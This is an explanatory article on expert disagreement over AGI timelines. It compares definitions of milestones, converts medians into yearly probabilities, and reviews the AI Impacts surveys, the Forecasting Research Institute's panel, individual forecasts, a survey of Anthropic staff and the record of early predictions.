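# Expert disagreement over AGI timelines and how to weigh it

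## What an AGI forecast says, and what the two sides claim

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. Researchers have pursued it since the field began in the 1950s, and they have never agreed on how far away it is. A forecaster's full timeline is a probability distribution over the date when a specified kind of AI arrives.

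Some researchers and laboratory leaders expect AGI by about 2030. They think present methods will probably produce it, given more computing power and a few improvements of the kind laboratories already make. Others think the field still lacks essential ideas about intelligence. Nobody knows how many are missing or how hard they are to find, so these sceptics spread their probability for AGI's arrival over many decades.

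People who know each other's arguments well can still end up very far apart. In 2025 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, who both write about the risks of AI, argued the question out in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* Benson-Tilsen quoted Demski's probability of AGI by 2030 as 60%. He himself gave under 4% to the chance that the work of OpenAI and similar laboratories would lead to AGI by then. (Demski spoke of an earlier 50%, and finished near 30%.)

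The two numbers measure slightly different things. Benson-Tilsen's 4% covers the research programmes now running and excludes discoveries from elsewhere. Demski was forecasting what he preferred to call artificial superintelligence (ASI), which can do almost anything better than humans can. Differences like these may explain some of the gap between any two forecasts, so it helps to correct for them before weighing anyone's reasons.

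### The bars side by side

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about two milestones, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL). Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines AGI. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has one question on "weakly general" AI and another on "general" AI. Manifold's prediction market *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* uses the same criteria as the Metaculus question on "general" AI. The Forecasting Research Institute polls a standing panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters, and gives its own criteria in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts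 from a much narrower milestone, the "automated coder".

| Bar | What the AI must do | Cost and other terms |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task better than human workers, unaided | Cheaper than the workers; feasibility counts, adoption does not |
| FAOL | Every occupation better than human workers, unaided | Same as HLMI |
| Davidson's AGI | Virtually any cognitive task as well as any human | No dearer than a human; several programs may share the work |
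| Metaculus, "weakly general" | Pass a typed Turing test, score 90% on a test of ambiguous pronouns, reach the 75th percentile in SAT maths, explore the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* | One unified system; no cost limit |
| Metaculus, "general" | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a model car by robot, answer expert questions in many fields, solve interview-level coding problems | One unified system; no cost limit |
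| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | Beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks | On sale commercially; running cost at most five times that of human labour |
| Automated coder | All the coding work of a project that is building AGI | Replaces the project's whole coding staff |
| Benson-Tilsen's AGI | Originate ideas instead of copying them | No agreed test |

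Physical work makes the largest difference. HLMI and FAOL include surgery and house wiring, and the harder Metaculus question includes a little robotics, while the other definitions require no physical work. Cost also matters, because the Forecasting Research Institute lets an AI cost up to five times as much as the human, while Davidson requires it to cost no more. If running costs halved every year, this difference alone would separate the two dates by about 2.3 years.

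Benson-Tilsen's criterion is of a different kind because it concerns how a system acquires its abilities. A child who works out the concept of a chair before learning the word has originated the idea, even though billions of people already had it. In his earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he defined AGI by its effects, as something that changes the world the way humanity did, by figuring out how to figure things out. By his standard, a system could pass every test in the table's Metaculus rows and still not qualify.

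One person can therefore give dates decades apart for different milestones without contradiction. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to take over all coding in 2030 and master the rest of desk work four years later, but expects robots to lag until 2055. She should answer 2030 for the automated coder, 2034 for the Forecasting Research Institute's milestone and 2055 for FAOL. Her forecasts are consistent as long as she never gives a harder milestone a higher probability by some date than an easier one that it includes.

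Forecasters disagree about how far apart the dates for different definitions of AGI should be. Eli Lifland of AI Futures Project gives a 60% chance that superintelligence follows the automated coder within three years, so for him the choice of definition matters little beyond that first milestone. It matters much more for someone who expects slow progress in robotics or research judgement. Ajeya Cotra warned in 2026 on her blog *Planned Obsolescence* that for people with timelines of a few years, a change of definition "can easily double or triple your median forecast". She distinguishes three milestones: adequacy, when AI could keep a field moving at all without humans; parity, when losing the AIs would hurt the field more than losing the people; and supremacy, when the people only get in the way. For AI research, she expects adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after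 that and supremacy within one more.

Forecast dates can differ for reasons other than how demanding the definitions of AGI are. Respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 but of FAOL only by 2116. Yet an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans should already be able to do every occupation, or very nearly. If anything, HLMI is harder to achieve. Separate groups answered the two questions, so the inconsistency is between the groups' forecasts, not within any individual's. Grace and colleagues could not explain it. They suggest, among other things, that respondents who first think through particular jobs become more cautious, or that some took FAOL to mean actual adoption. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the same pattern in the 2016 round of the survey, with a 50% chance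 of full automation within 122 years. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* adds that writers have reported the HLMI figures far more widely, so headlines about when "experts expect AGI" have usually been based on the earlier of the two dates.

### Claims that AGI already exists

Some people said in 2026 that AGI had already arrived. That claim is defensible if "general" means only "not narrow", since a language model can discuss law, write code and explain category theory, while a chess program can only play chess. Demski used the word in this sense in 2025, calling existing systems AGI and reserving ASI for the dangerous kind still to come. Benson-Tilsen rejected this usage because half of their debate was about whether those systems had general intelligence at all.

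Thresholds defined by tests also lend the claim some support. On Metaculus's "weakly general" question, forecasters have given a 25% chance that a qualifying system will be announced by 23 September 2026, and a 50% chance by 3 September 2027. An early version of the question was titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?* Anyone who took that title to mean that a qualifying system is AGI could reasonably think AGI is close or already here.

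But tests like these have a poor record as measures of general ability. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes that a machine could become a chess champion without the general intelligence to play checkers, and that for decades people thought the Turing test almost impossible to pass. The Metaculus tasks are also short, so a system could complete all of them and still be unable to hold a job for a month.

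The claim looks weak under definitions of AGI that concern work. Cotra judged in 2026 that if AI agents replaced every human in AI research, progress would probably grind to a halt within weeks, though she said she would not be totally shocked to learn that AI had already reached adequacy. AI research consists of cognitive tasks, so a system that gets stuck at it without people has not met Davidson's definition.

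### Medians, dates and yearly chances

Forecasts that use the same definition of AGI can still take different forms. A median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. Other forecasters give a probability by a fixed date, such as "60% by 2030". A hazard rate is the chance that AGI arrives in the next year, given that it has not arrived yet.

If the hazard rate *h* stays the same every year, the chance of getting through *t* years without AGI is (1 − *h*)^*t*, and the chance of arrival within *t* years is

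P(*t*) = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*.

The median *m* is the number of years at which this reaches one half. Solving for *h* gives *h* = 1 − 2^(−1/*m*), and so

P(*t*) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*).

A late median does not rule out early AGI. Suppose someone in 2026 gives a median of 2050, which is 24 years away. If the hazard rate is constant, it is 1 − 2^(−1/24), or about 2.8% a year, and the chance of AGI by 2030 is 1 − 2^(−4/24), or about 11%.

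The same formula also converts a five-year probability into a yearly one. Benson-Tilsen attributed to Demski a 60% chance of AGI within five years, which is about 17% a year. Benson-Tilsen's own estimate was 4%, or about 0.8% a year, so the two yearly figures differ by a factor of about twenty.

Real forecasts need not have a constant hazard. The HLMI forecast of late 2023, with a median 24 years away, is close to having one. It gave a 10% chance by 2027, and the formula gives 11%. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts also had a median 24 years away in spring 2026, but they put only 25% on arrival by 2039, while a constant hazard would have reached 25% by 2036. Their yearly chance rises with time, and a Weibull curve through their quartiles, which lets the hazard rise steadily, gives only about 5% for the first four years.

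A forecast can instead be front-loaded. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in each of the next four years, while spending on computing power grows rapidly, and about 1.35% a year after that. The median is again 24 years, but the chance of AGI within four years is 34%.

| Yearly chance | Within 4 years | Within 10 | Within 24 | Within 40 | New median wait if 4 years pass without AGI |
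|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 2.8% | 11% | 25% | 50% | 69% | 24 years |
| Front-loaded, 10% then 1.35% | 34% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 51 years |
| Rising, fitted to the 2026 panel | 5% | 18% | 50% | 76% | 21 years |

So you can't infer much from a median alone about the next few years, or about how the forecaster should react if 2030 passes without AGI. A forecaster who assumes a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of AGI each year if it hasn't yet arrived, would still expect the same remaining wait. One who had put more of the probability in the early years would have to more than double hers.

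Forecasters disagree about whether the yearly chance of AGI, if it has not yet arrived, will fall or rise over time. Demski said that his would plummet after 2030, because investment in computing cannot keep growing at its present rate and failure by then would count against current methods. Lifland's forecast for the automated coder, made at the end of 2025, also implies a falling yearly chance. Its median is mid-2032, but it does not reach 90% until 2085, whereas with a constant yearly chance it would do so before 2050. Benson-Tilsen's earlier essay has the chance rising at first, with 3–10% over the first 10 to 15 years and 40–45% over the following 45. The yearly chance is therefore at most about 1% at first and around 1.3% later.

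### Conditions attached to a forecast

Many published probabilities hold only if something else is true. Grace and colleagues told respondents to the HLMI question to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", and gave no such instruction for FAOL. A war or a collapse that stops research therefore lies outside the HLMI number. To bring it back in, a reader can use

P(AGI) = P(AGI | C) × P(C) + P(AGI | not C) × P(not C),

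where C is the condition. Say a forecaster gives 50% by 2047 without disruption, 20% with it, and an 85% chance that no disruption occurs. The unconditional figure is 0.85 × 50% + 0.15 × 20%, about 46%. That is a small correction, and it grows with the length of the forecast and with the reader's pessimism about the world.

A stronger assumption is that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no law, pause or shortage of money slowing it. The survey's questions about single tasks come close to this, because they count a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the system within a year if it chose to. The resulting dates are for when AI could arrive, and it may actually arrive later or never. Benson-Tilsen's forecast is unconditional, and part of its long tail covers the possibility of civilisational collapse and a small chance that humanity agrees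 not to build AGI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Without that assumption, the median is the year by which the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 62.5% is 50%. The experts' conditional probability is 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the unconditional median is around 2057. This is approximate because it combines the medians of two separate answers. The panel was also forecasting when most panelists will agree that AGI exists, which may not be when it arrives. The two are easy to confuse, and a comment under the Institute's *Introducing LEAP* notes a correction to an earlier report on this point. The average expert expected 23% of panelists to say that AI had followed a "rapid" path by 2030, but that number had been presented to readers as the probability of the path itself.

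### Comparable cases and the details of the case

Forecasters also differ in which evidence they allow themselves to use. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only how much labour and computing power went into AI each year, and that AGI has not appeared. That person has to reason from comparable cases, such as other ambitious technologies that a serious field tried to build. Davidson's central estimate, as of the end of 2020, was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (about 0.5% a year), with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

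AI Futures Project forecasts with a detailed model. The group extends the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, guesses what length would amount to an automated coder, and then adjusts for growth in computing power and for AI's help with AI research. This approach uses far more of what is known in the 2020s, but it can also go wrong in more places. Only some of the model's inputs rest on data, and changes in the modelling moved the group's median for full coding automation by three to five years, more than new evidence did. Lifland set his own median at mid-2032, later than the model's late 2030, mainly to allow for flaws he could not identify and for a possible shortage of training data.

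The two kinds of reasoning can be combined by starting with the comparable cases. Davidson offers his 8% as a prior, the probability a person should hold before looking at what current systems can do, and expects readers to raise or lower it as they examine the details. His figure already reflects the failure to build AGI between 1956 and 2020, so a reader who lowers it because of that failure counts the same evidence twice.

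## Reading current surveys, panels and individual forecasts

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, led surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Her team asks people who have published at leading AI venues when machines will be able to do particular tasks, particular jobs and finally everything. The questions have hardly changed, so it is fair to compare results across rounds.

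AI Impacts ran the latest survey round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to the Hungarian business news site Portfolio (2026), respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance by 2042, but full automation of labour (FAOL) a 50% chance only by 2098.

| Round | Answers analysed | Response rate | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap in years |
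|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | About 17% | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 | About 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Sources differ by one year on the 2022 result for HLMI, but the difference is unimportant. Portfolio gives 2059, while Grace and colleagues describe their 2047 date as 13 years earlier than the 2022 result, which implies 2060.

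The expected wait has shrunk much faster than time has passed, falling by 27 years in eight, from 45 years in 2016 to 18 at the end of 2024. The expected date barely moved before 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives 2060 for a separate survey from 2019, although AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that the 2019 survey worded many questions differently, including the definition of HLMI. Between summer 2022 and October 2023, the expected date moved 13 years earlier.

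Some of that jump may reflect a change in who answered. In 2023 AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues, up from two. The 2024 round kept the same six, so the further five-year move is easier to read as a real change in opinion, though a smaller share of people replied.

As of December 2026, these answers are two years old. The respondents had seen no model released in 2025 or 2026, so 2042 is a poor guide to what researchers think now.

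### How many answers become one date

AI Impacts asks some respondents how likely HLMI is within a stated number of years, and asks others for the year in which its probability will reach a stated level. The two forms are logically equivalent, so someone who names 2045 as the 50% year should also answer 50% when asked how likely HLMI is by 2045.

People's answers shift with the form of the question. Grace explains in *FAQ* that earlier rounds showed that framing choices affect the forecasts even when they shouldn't, so her team has kept every version and reports the differences. One plausible reason is that respondents take the numbers in a question as a clue to what a sensible answer would be. Someone who reads "within ten years" might first picture the near future, while someone asked to name a 90% year might first look for a date that feels safe.

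You can check your own forecast for this. If you settle on a 50% chance of AGI by 2040, you can set that number aside for a day and then estimate the chances by 2035, 2040 and 2060. If you now give 2040 a 35% chance, your forecast isn't stable yet, and it would be more honest to work with the range.

The next step is to combine the respondents' answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on the 2016 round, gives the year in which the respondents' average probability reaches 50%. To find that year, the analysts treat each person's answers as a curve of probability over time and average the curves year by year.

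Averaging people's probability curves is quite different from averaging their dates. If three researchers have medians 10, 30 and 300 years away, each with a constant yearly chance of AGI, the average of their dates is 113 years. The average of their curves reaches 50% after about 33 years, because the third researcher can lower the average probability only by a limited amount, however late the date.

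A large group of such people can still shift the result a lot. If 40% of respondents give almost no chance before 2100, the other 60% must average 83% for the pooled figure to reach 50%. So a late pooled date may mean that most people are moderately cautious, or that a large minority expects a very long wait while everyone else expects a short one. AI Impacts noted that individuals disagreed a lot in the 2023 round. It has also published a reanalysis of the 2023 data with open-source code, so anyone who doubts a choice in the averaging can try another.

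### What to do with the gap between HLMI and FAOL

The 56-year gap between 2042 and 2098 is harder to deal with, because the two milestones are so similar that their dates should be close together.

The gap must come from how people understand the two questions or how they think about them, because differences between the people answering can't explain it. Grace writes that her team sends most questions to a randomly chosen 5% to 50% of respondents, so the people who forecast FAOL are a fair sample of the whole group. Few people skipped questions, either. In 2023, an average of 96% of those who saw a question answered it, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The most-skipped question, which one in ten left blank, was when AI could take over the job of AI researcher.

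It matters a great deal for the next few years. Assume that the yearly chance is constant, which fits these surveys well: in 2023 respondents gave FAOL a 10% chance by 2037 and 50% by 2116, and a constant chance with that median gives 9.9% by 2037. The HLMI median of 2042 then implies

1 − 2^(−6/18) ≈ 21%

by the end of 2030, six years after the survey. The FAOL median of 2098, which was 74 years away, implies

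1 − 2^(−6/74) ≈ 5%.

So a journalist can cite the same group of researchers for either number, depending on the question quoted. A reader who sees no reason to trust one wording over the other can give each half the weight, which yields 13% by the end of 2030 and a median around 2058. Nobody in the survey gave this combined forecast, so I would not call it the researchers' "true" opinion, but it uses both sets of answers and is hard to improve on without knowing why they differ.

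A second adjustment is for time that has already passed. Neither milestone had arrived by the end of 2026. Assuming a constant yearly chance, someone who held the HLMI forecast in 2024 and has learned nothing else since should now give HLMI a 14% chance of arriving in the four years to the end of 2030, down from 21% for the original six. But much else has happened in those two years, and a reader may want to raise the figure because of it.

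### Who answers and who stays away

For the 2024 round, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at the six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, about 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580.

That response rate is low but fairly normal. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, with around 10% expected for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A low rate distorts the result only if people who reply hold different views from people who don't. Her team tries to prevent this by paying respondents, sending many reminders and keeping the subject vague in the invitation, which in 2023 mentioned only "the future of AI progress".

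The team also looked up details of people who did not answer the 2023 survey. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely to answer as the average person, and those who did answer expected HLMI earlier, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the forecast slightly earlier. Women were about 66% as likely to answer, but they made up only about a tenth of the population, which limits how much their lower response rate could affect the forecast.

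The latest round probably has too few people from the leading laboratories. AI Impacts found its respondents through their publications, and Portfolio reports that frontier companies publish less and less at the venues the survey used. Researchers at those companies may well expect AGI sooner. If they should have made up a tenth of the sample and would have given HLMI a 60% chance by the end of 2030, the overall figure would rise from 21% to about 25%. Switching between HLMI and FAOL changes the figure much more.

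Selection can be more serious in surveys that recruit from particular communities. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three conferences in 2018. ICML and IJCAI were large and general, while HLAI was devoted to human-level AI. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of paid human tasks within 25 years, and 99% within 50. But the differences between conferences were statistically significant for every forecast. HLAI attendees gave earlier dates and were more certain.

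Something similar affected a well-known survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which 170 people answered in 2012 and 2013. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 came from the list of the hundred most-cited AI authors. Researchers who specialised in AGI were the keenest to take part. People don't usually spend a career on something they think is centuries away, so such a group would probably give early dates whatever the evidence was.

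### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, asks a standing panel new questions every month. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists, along with "superforecasters", who have very good records at predicting world events. In the wave from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the experts and superforecasters both gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. The conditional median was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

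LEAP's experts look more cautious than the AI Impacts respondents when one compares 2050 with 2042. The difference is larger than it looks, because LEAP's unconditional median is around 2057 and its milestone, which leaves out physical work, should arrive before HLMI. But 2057 is far earlier than the FAOL date of 2098, and almost the same as the 2058 that comes from weighting HLMI and FAOL equally. I think that last match is partly luck, since the milestones differ, but it suggests that the panel and the wider research community are closer than they appear from their headline numbers.

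In the same wave, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked when an AI would first succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. So the typical expert expects AI to do a full day's programming fairly reliably by 2030, but expects AGI to take about twenty years more. Someone who forecasts AGI for 2031 may agree with the panel about programming and differ only in expecting AGI to follow quickly.

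The panel's answers do not seem entirely consistent. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that by 2040 AI's effect on society would compare with that of agriculture, and another 11% that it would compare with the rise of humans, for a total of 35%. Yet their AGI answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (80% times 25%). The panellists may not be contradicting themselves, because the first figure is an average and the second comes from medians, and a few people with high probabilities can raise an average without changing the median. Some panellists may also think AI can transform society while still falling short of the 90th-percentile professional in a few occupations. Even so, a reader who takes only the AGI dates from this survey will underestimate how much the panel expects AI to change society.

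### Forecasting what other forecasters will say

LEAP panellists forecast when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The question can therefore be resolved clearly, even though there is no agreed test for AGI. But each answer combines a forecast of when AGI will arrive with a forecast of how long panellists will take to recognise it. An expert who expects that delay to be two years and answers 2050 is predicting AGI in 2048.

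For this question the effect is probably small. It was much larger in LEAP's question about the pace of AI by 2030, where the panel chose between slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose this scenario and 28% the slow one, but the Forecasting Research Institute's launch post reported these figures as the average expert's probabilities for the scenarios themselves, hence the correction mentioned in the previous section.

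It may seem that an expected share of 23% is near enough to a probability of 23%. It isn't. Let *p* be the expert's probability that AI really does take the rapid path. Let *a* be the share of panellists who would say so if it did, and *b* the share who would say so even if it didn't. The expected share is then

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

One expert might think the rapid path 30% likely, and expect 70% of the panel to recognise it if it happens and 3% to choose it wrongly if it doesn't. A second might think it only 10% likely, but expect 90% to recognise it and 16% to mistake lesser progress for it. Both would expect about 23% of the panel to choose the rapid path, so we can't tell from the published number which view an expert holds, even though the first thinks rapid progress three times as likely as the second does.

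### Forecasts from named people

Individual forecasts get a lot of attention, but they often spread without their definition of AGI. For example, Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital publishes a yearly *State of AI Report* that ends with predictions for the next twelve months. The last of the nine predictions in the October 2026 edition was "AGI 2027".

Benaich deserves credit for scoring his own predictions each autumn, and for counting a prediction with several parts as correct only if every part came true. But in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether his prediction of AGI in 2027 can be scored, Lee (2026) notes that the report never defines AGI. The prediction could come true next year under some of the definitions in the previous section, though under others that would be astonishing. Benaich also gives no probability, so we can't tell whether he thinks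 AGI in 2027 is nearly certain or just likely enough to be interesting.

Scott Alexander's forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* is much easier to use. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. These three points imply a nearly constant chance of AGI arriving in any given year if it hasn't already, about 5.6% between 2027 and 2034 and about 6.1% from then until 2045. Interpolating gives about 37% by 2030.

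Alexander also expects a delay between when AI could do 90% of these jobs and when it actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the delay is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. He could therefore be right about AGI in 2034 even if most offices still look fairly familiar in 2040, so employment figures would be the wrong way to check his forecast.

The table lists these forecasts alongside the surveys. The last column compares them all at the same date, as far as their stated numbers allow.

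| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | When made | Chance by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benaich, as reported by Lee | "AGI", undefined | 2027 | October 2026 | No probability given |
| Metaculus forecasters | "Weakly general" AI, which passes four short tests | 50% by 3 September 2027 | Before 23 September 2026 | Over 50% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, as reported by Lee | Automated coder | 2028 | April 2026 | Probably over 50% |
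| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | Automated coder | 50% by mid-2032 | End of 2025 | Under 50% |
| Scott Alexander, Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% by 2034 | Undated | About 37% |
| AI researchers, as reported by Portfolio | HLMI | 50% by 2042 | December 2024 | About 21% |
| LEAP experts, Forecasting Research Institute | Panel majority agrees AI beats 90th-percentile professionals at desk work | 80% by 2100; if so, median 2050 | April–May 2026 | About 4% |
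| AI researchers, as reported by Portfolio | FAOL | 50% by 2098 | December 2024 | About 5% |

The two survey figures in the last column assume a constant yearly chance. The LEAP figure is the experts' 80% multiplied by the 5% derived from their quartiles in the previous section.

The rows with the earliest dates also have the easiest milestones, or no definition at all. An automated coder, for example, needs no skill at law or surgery. So the spread from 2027 to 2098 greatly exaggerates how much these people disagree about the future. The different milestones don't explain all of the disagreement, though. Alexander's milestone and LEAP's both concern office work, but his probability of reaching his by 2030 is roughly nine times LEAP's probability for its own. LEAP's milestone is harder to reach, but I doubt that this accounts for a factor of nine.

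Kokotajlo and Lifland belong to the same small group, helped build the same model and are forecasting the same milestone, yet their dates are about four years apart. They made the forecasts a few months apart, so some of the gap may reflect new information rather than disagreement. The gap is still a useful lower limit on the uncertainty in anyone's forecast of the date.

The Metaculus forecast changes whenever the site's users change their minds, so a date copied from it is only current on the day it was copied. The forecast in the table must come from before 23 September 2026, because it gives a 25% chance of AGI by that day. Anyone using it should look up the current one.

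### What people inside a laboratory expect

People at the leading laboratories tend to give earlier dates for AGI than outside experts. Portfolio mentions that LEAP's median expert expects considerably less progress than the heads of those laboratories do. An October 2026 survey shows that many people besides the executives share the executives' expectations.

In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared the views of staff at the AI developer Anthropic with those of the American public. By 2030, 91% of staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff also expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. The surveys covered 1,334 employees and 10,980 members of the public in August 2026, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than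 Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. In a further survey of 7,613 adults in September, the share expecting AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 was 44%. With samples that large, chance alone is unlikely to explain the five-point rise.

None of these figures is a probability of AGI. A system could satisfy the Nobel question with one discovery and still be unable to run a small shop. The 91% figure is the share of employees who expect such a discovery. If every employee thought it 60% likely, all of them might say they expected it, and the reported figure could be 100%.

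TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of both Anthropic employees and the public think current systems can already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. But nine in ten employees expect AI to do such research on its own by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. The article argues that if privileged access to the models explained this gap, the two groups should also disagree about what AI can do now.

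That argument is reasonable but incomplete. Staff may have seen how quickly successive models improved inside the company, which would change their view of the future more than of today. Experience with AI seems to matter among the public too. Of Americans who regularly use it at work, 56% expect that by 2030 it will be able to do at least seven of eight listed tasks, ranging from routine email to the Nobel-level discovery. The figure is 28% among those who have never tried it and 96% at Anthropic. But use alone doesn't explain the whole gap with Anthropic's staff. Americans in computing, engineering and science who use AI regularly think it will be able to do 40% of their work by 2030, while Anthropic's staff say 75%.

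At least three things could account for what remains: employees know more about what is coming, people who already expected rapid progress were more likely to apply for a job there, and employees gain if others share their expectations, because the value of an AI company depends heavily on what buyers and investors think its products will do. The survey can't separate these explanations. The section on combining forecasts discusses how much to discount a forecast for the forecaster's interests.

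### A small poll that cuts both ways

The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, all of whom had published or contributed to work on AI or machine learning. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) gives the poll's definition of AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. By that standard, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. A majority (52.4%) also said that reaching AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought present methods are enough and 26.2% thought they might be.

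Even with a random sample of 103 people, the margin of error on the 52.4% figure would be about plus or minus ten points. There is little reason to think this sample was random, so I wouldn't use it to make claims about what most AI researchers believe.

The poll is more useful for testing the assumption, common in arguments about timelines, that people who think essential ideas are missing also expect a long wait. Its percentages imply that, of 103 respondents, 68 said AGI exists or will come within five years and 54 said it needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 19 must have given both answers. Some may have been careless, but it is coherent to think that AGI needs a breakthrough and that one is coming soon, especially with so many people and so much money devoted to finding one. A forecaster who thinks ideas are missing still has to estimate how long they will take to find before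 giving a date. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* adds that the share who see a need for a breakthrough rises to 69.6% for artificial superintelligence.

### Checking a new forecast

New numbers of this kind appear every month. Five questions catch most of the mistakes people make with them.

- Who answered? Look for the number of people invited as well as the number who replied, and for how the organisers found them. Then think about who would have been keenest to take part.
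- What were they forecasting? Write down the definition before looking at the date. Check also whether the figure is a probability, the share of people who hold an opinion, or a guess about what other people will say.
- When did they answer? The publication date can be nearly two years too late. For a forecast that updates continuously, note the day of the reading.
- What did the question take for granted? If it assumed that AGI arrives this century, or that no disaster interrupts research, correct for that before comparing the figure with an unconditional one.
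- What do the forecasters stand to gain or lose? Shares in an AI company are the obvious case, but a researcher who has spent years publicly dismissing the technology has something at stake too.

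## Checking the record of long-range forecasts of human-level AI

It is too early to tell which of the current forecasts in the previous section are accurate. But researchers have been forecasting human-level AI since the 1950s, and some of the dates they gave have passed without it arriving. Sceptics often cite those failures as a reason to ignore the new forecasts. Their case usually rests on a few famous quotations, so the wording, date and context of each matter.

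### What the pioneers forecast

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (August 1955), which gave the field its name, contains no date for human-level AI. In it, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues proposed that ten people study the subject for two months. They conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence, and listed problems to work on, including language, abstract concepts and self-improvement. For the summer itself, they made the ambitious but limited claim that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems".

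Muehlhauser (2016), working for Open Philanthropy, tracked down the originals of many early forecasts to read them in context. In the best known, Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date this forecast to 1965, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, so the twenty years ended in 1980.

Simon added that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as rough manual work and face-to-face service. Muehlhauser therefore thinks it unclear whether Simon meant human-level AI. That doubt seems only partly justified. People can have a comparative advantage even if machines are better at everything, because it lies in whatever machines beat them at by the smallest margin. Simon's literal forecast was of a technical ability that machines did not have in 1980 or for decades afterwards. In 1957 he had also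 predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years.

The mathematician I. J. Good was more careful about uncertainty. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. His guess assumed that people would manage it within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year of an "explosive development in science" led by machines. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than the date he had given in 1962.

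Marvin Minsky said in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He was 33 and lived until 2016, but the word "may" makes the forecast almost impossible to prove wrong. In 1967 he was much more definite, saying he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 30 years, that forecast failed in 1997.

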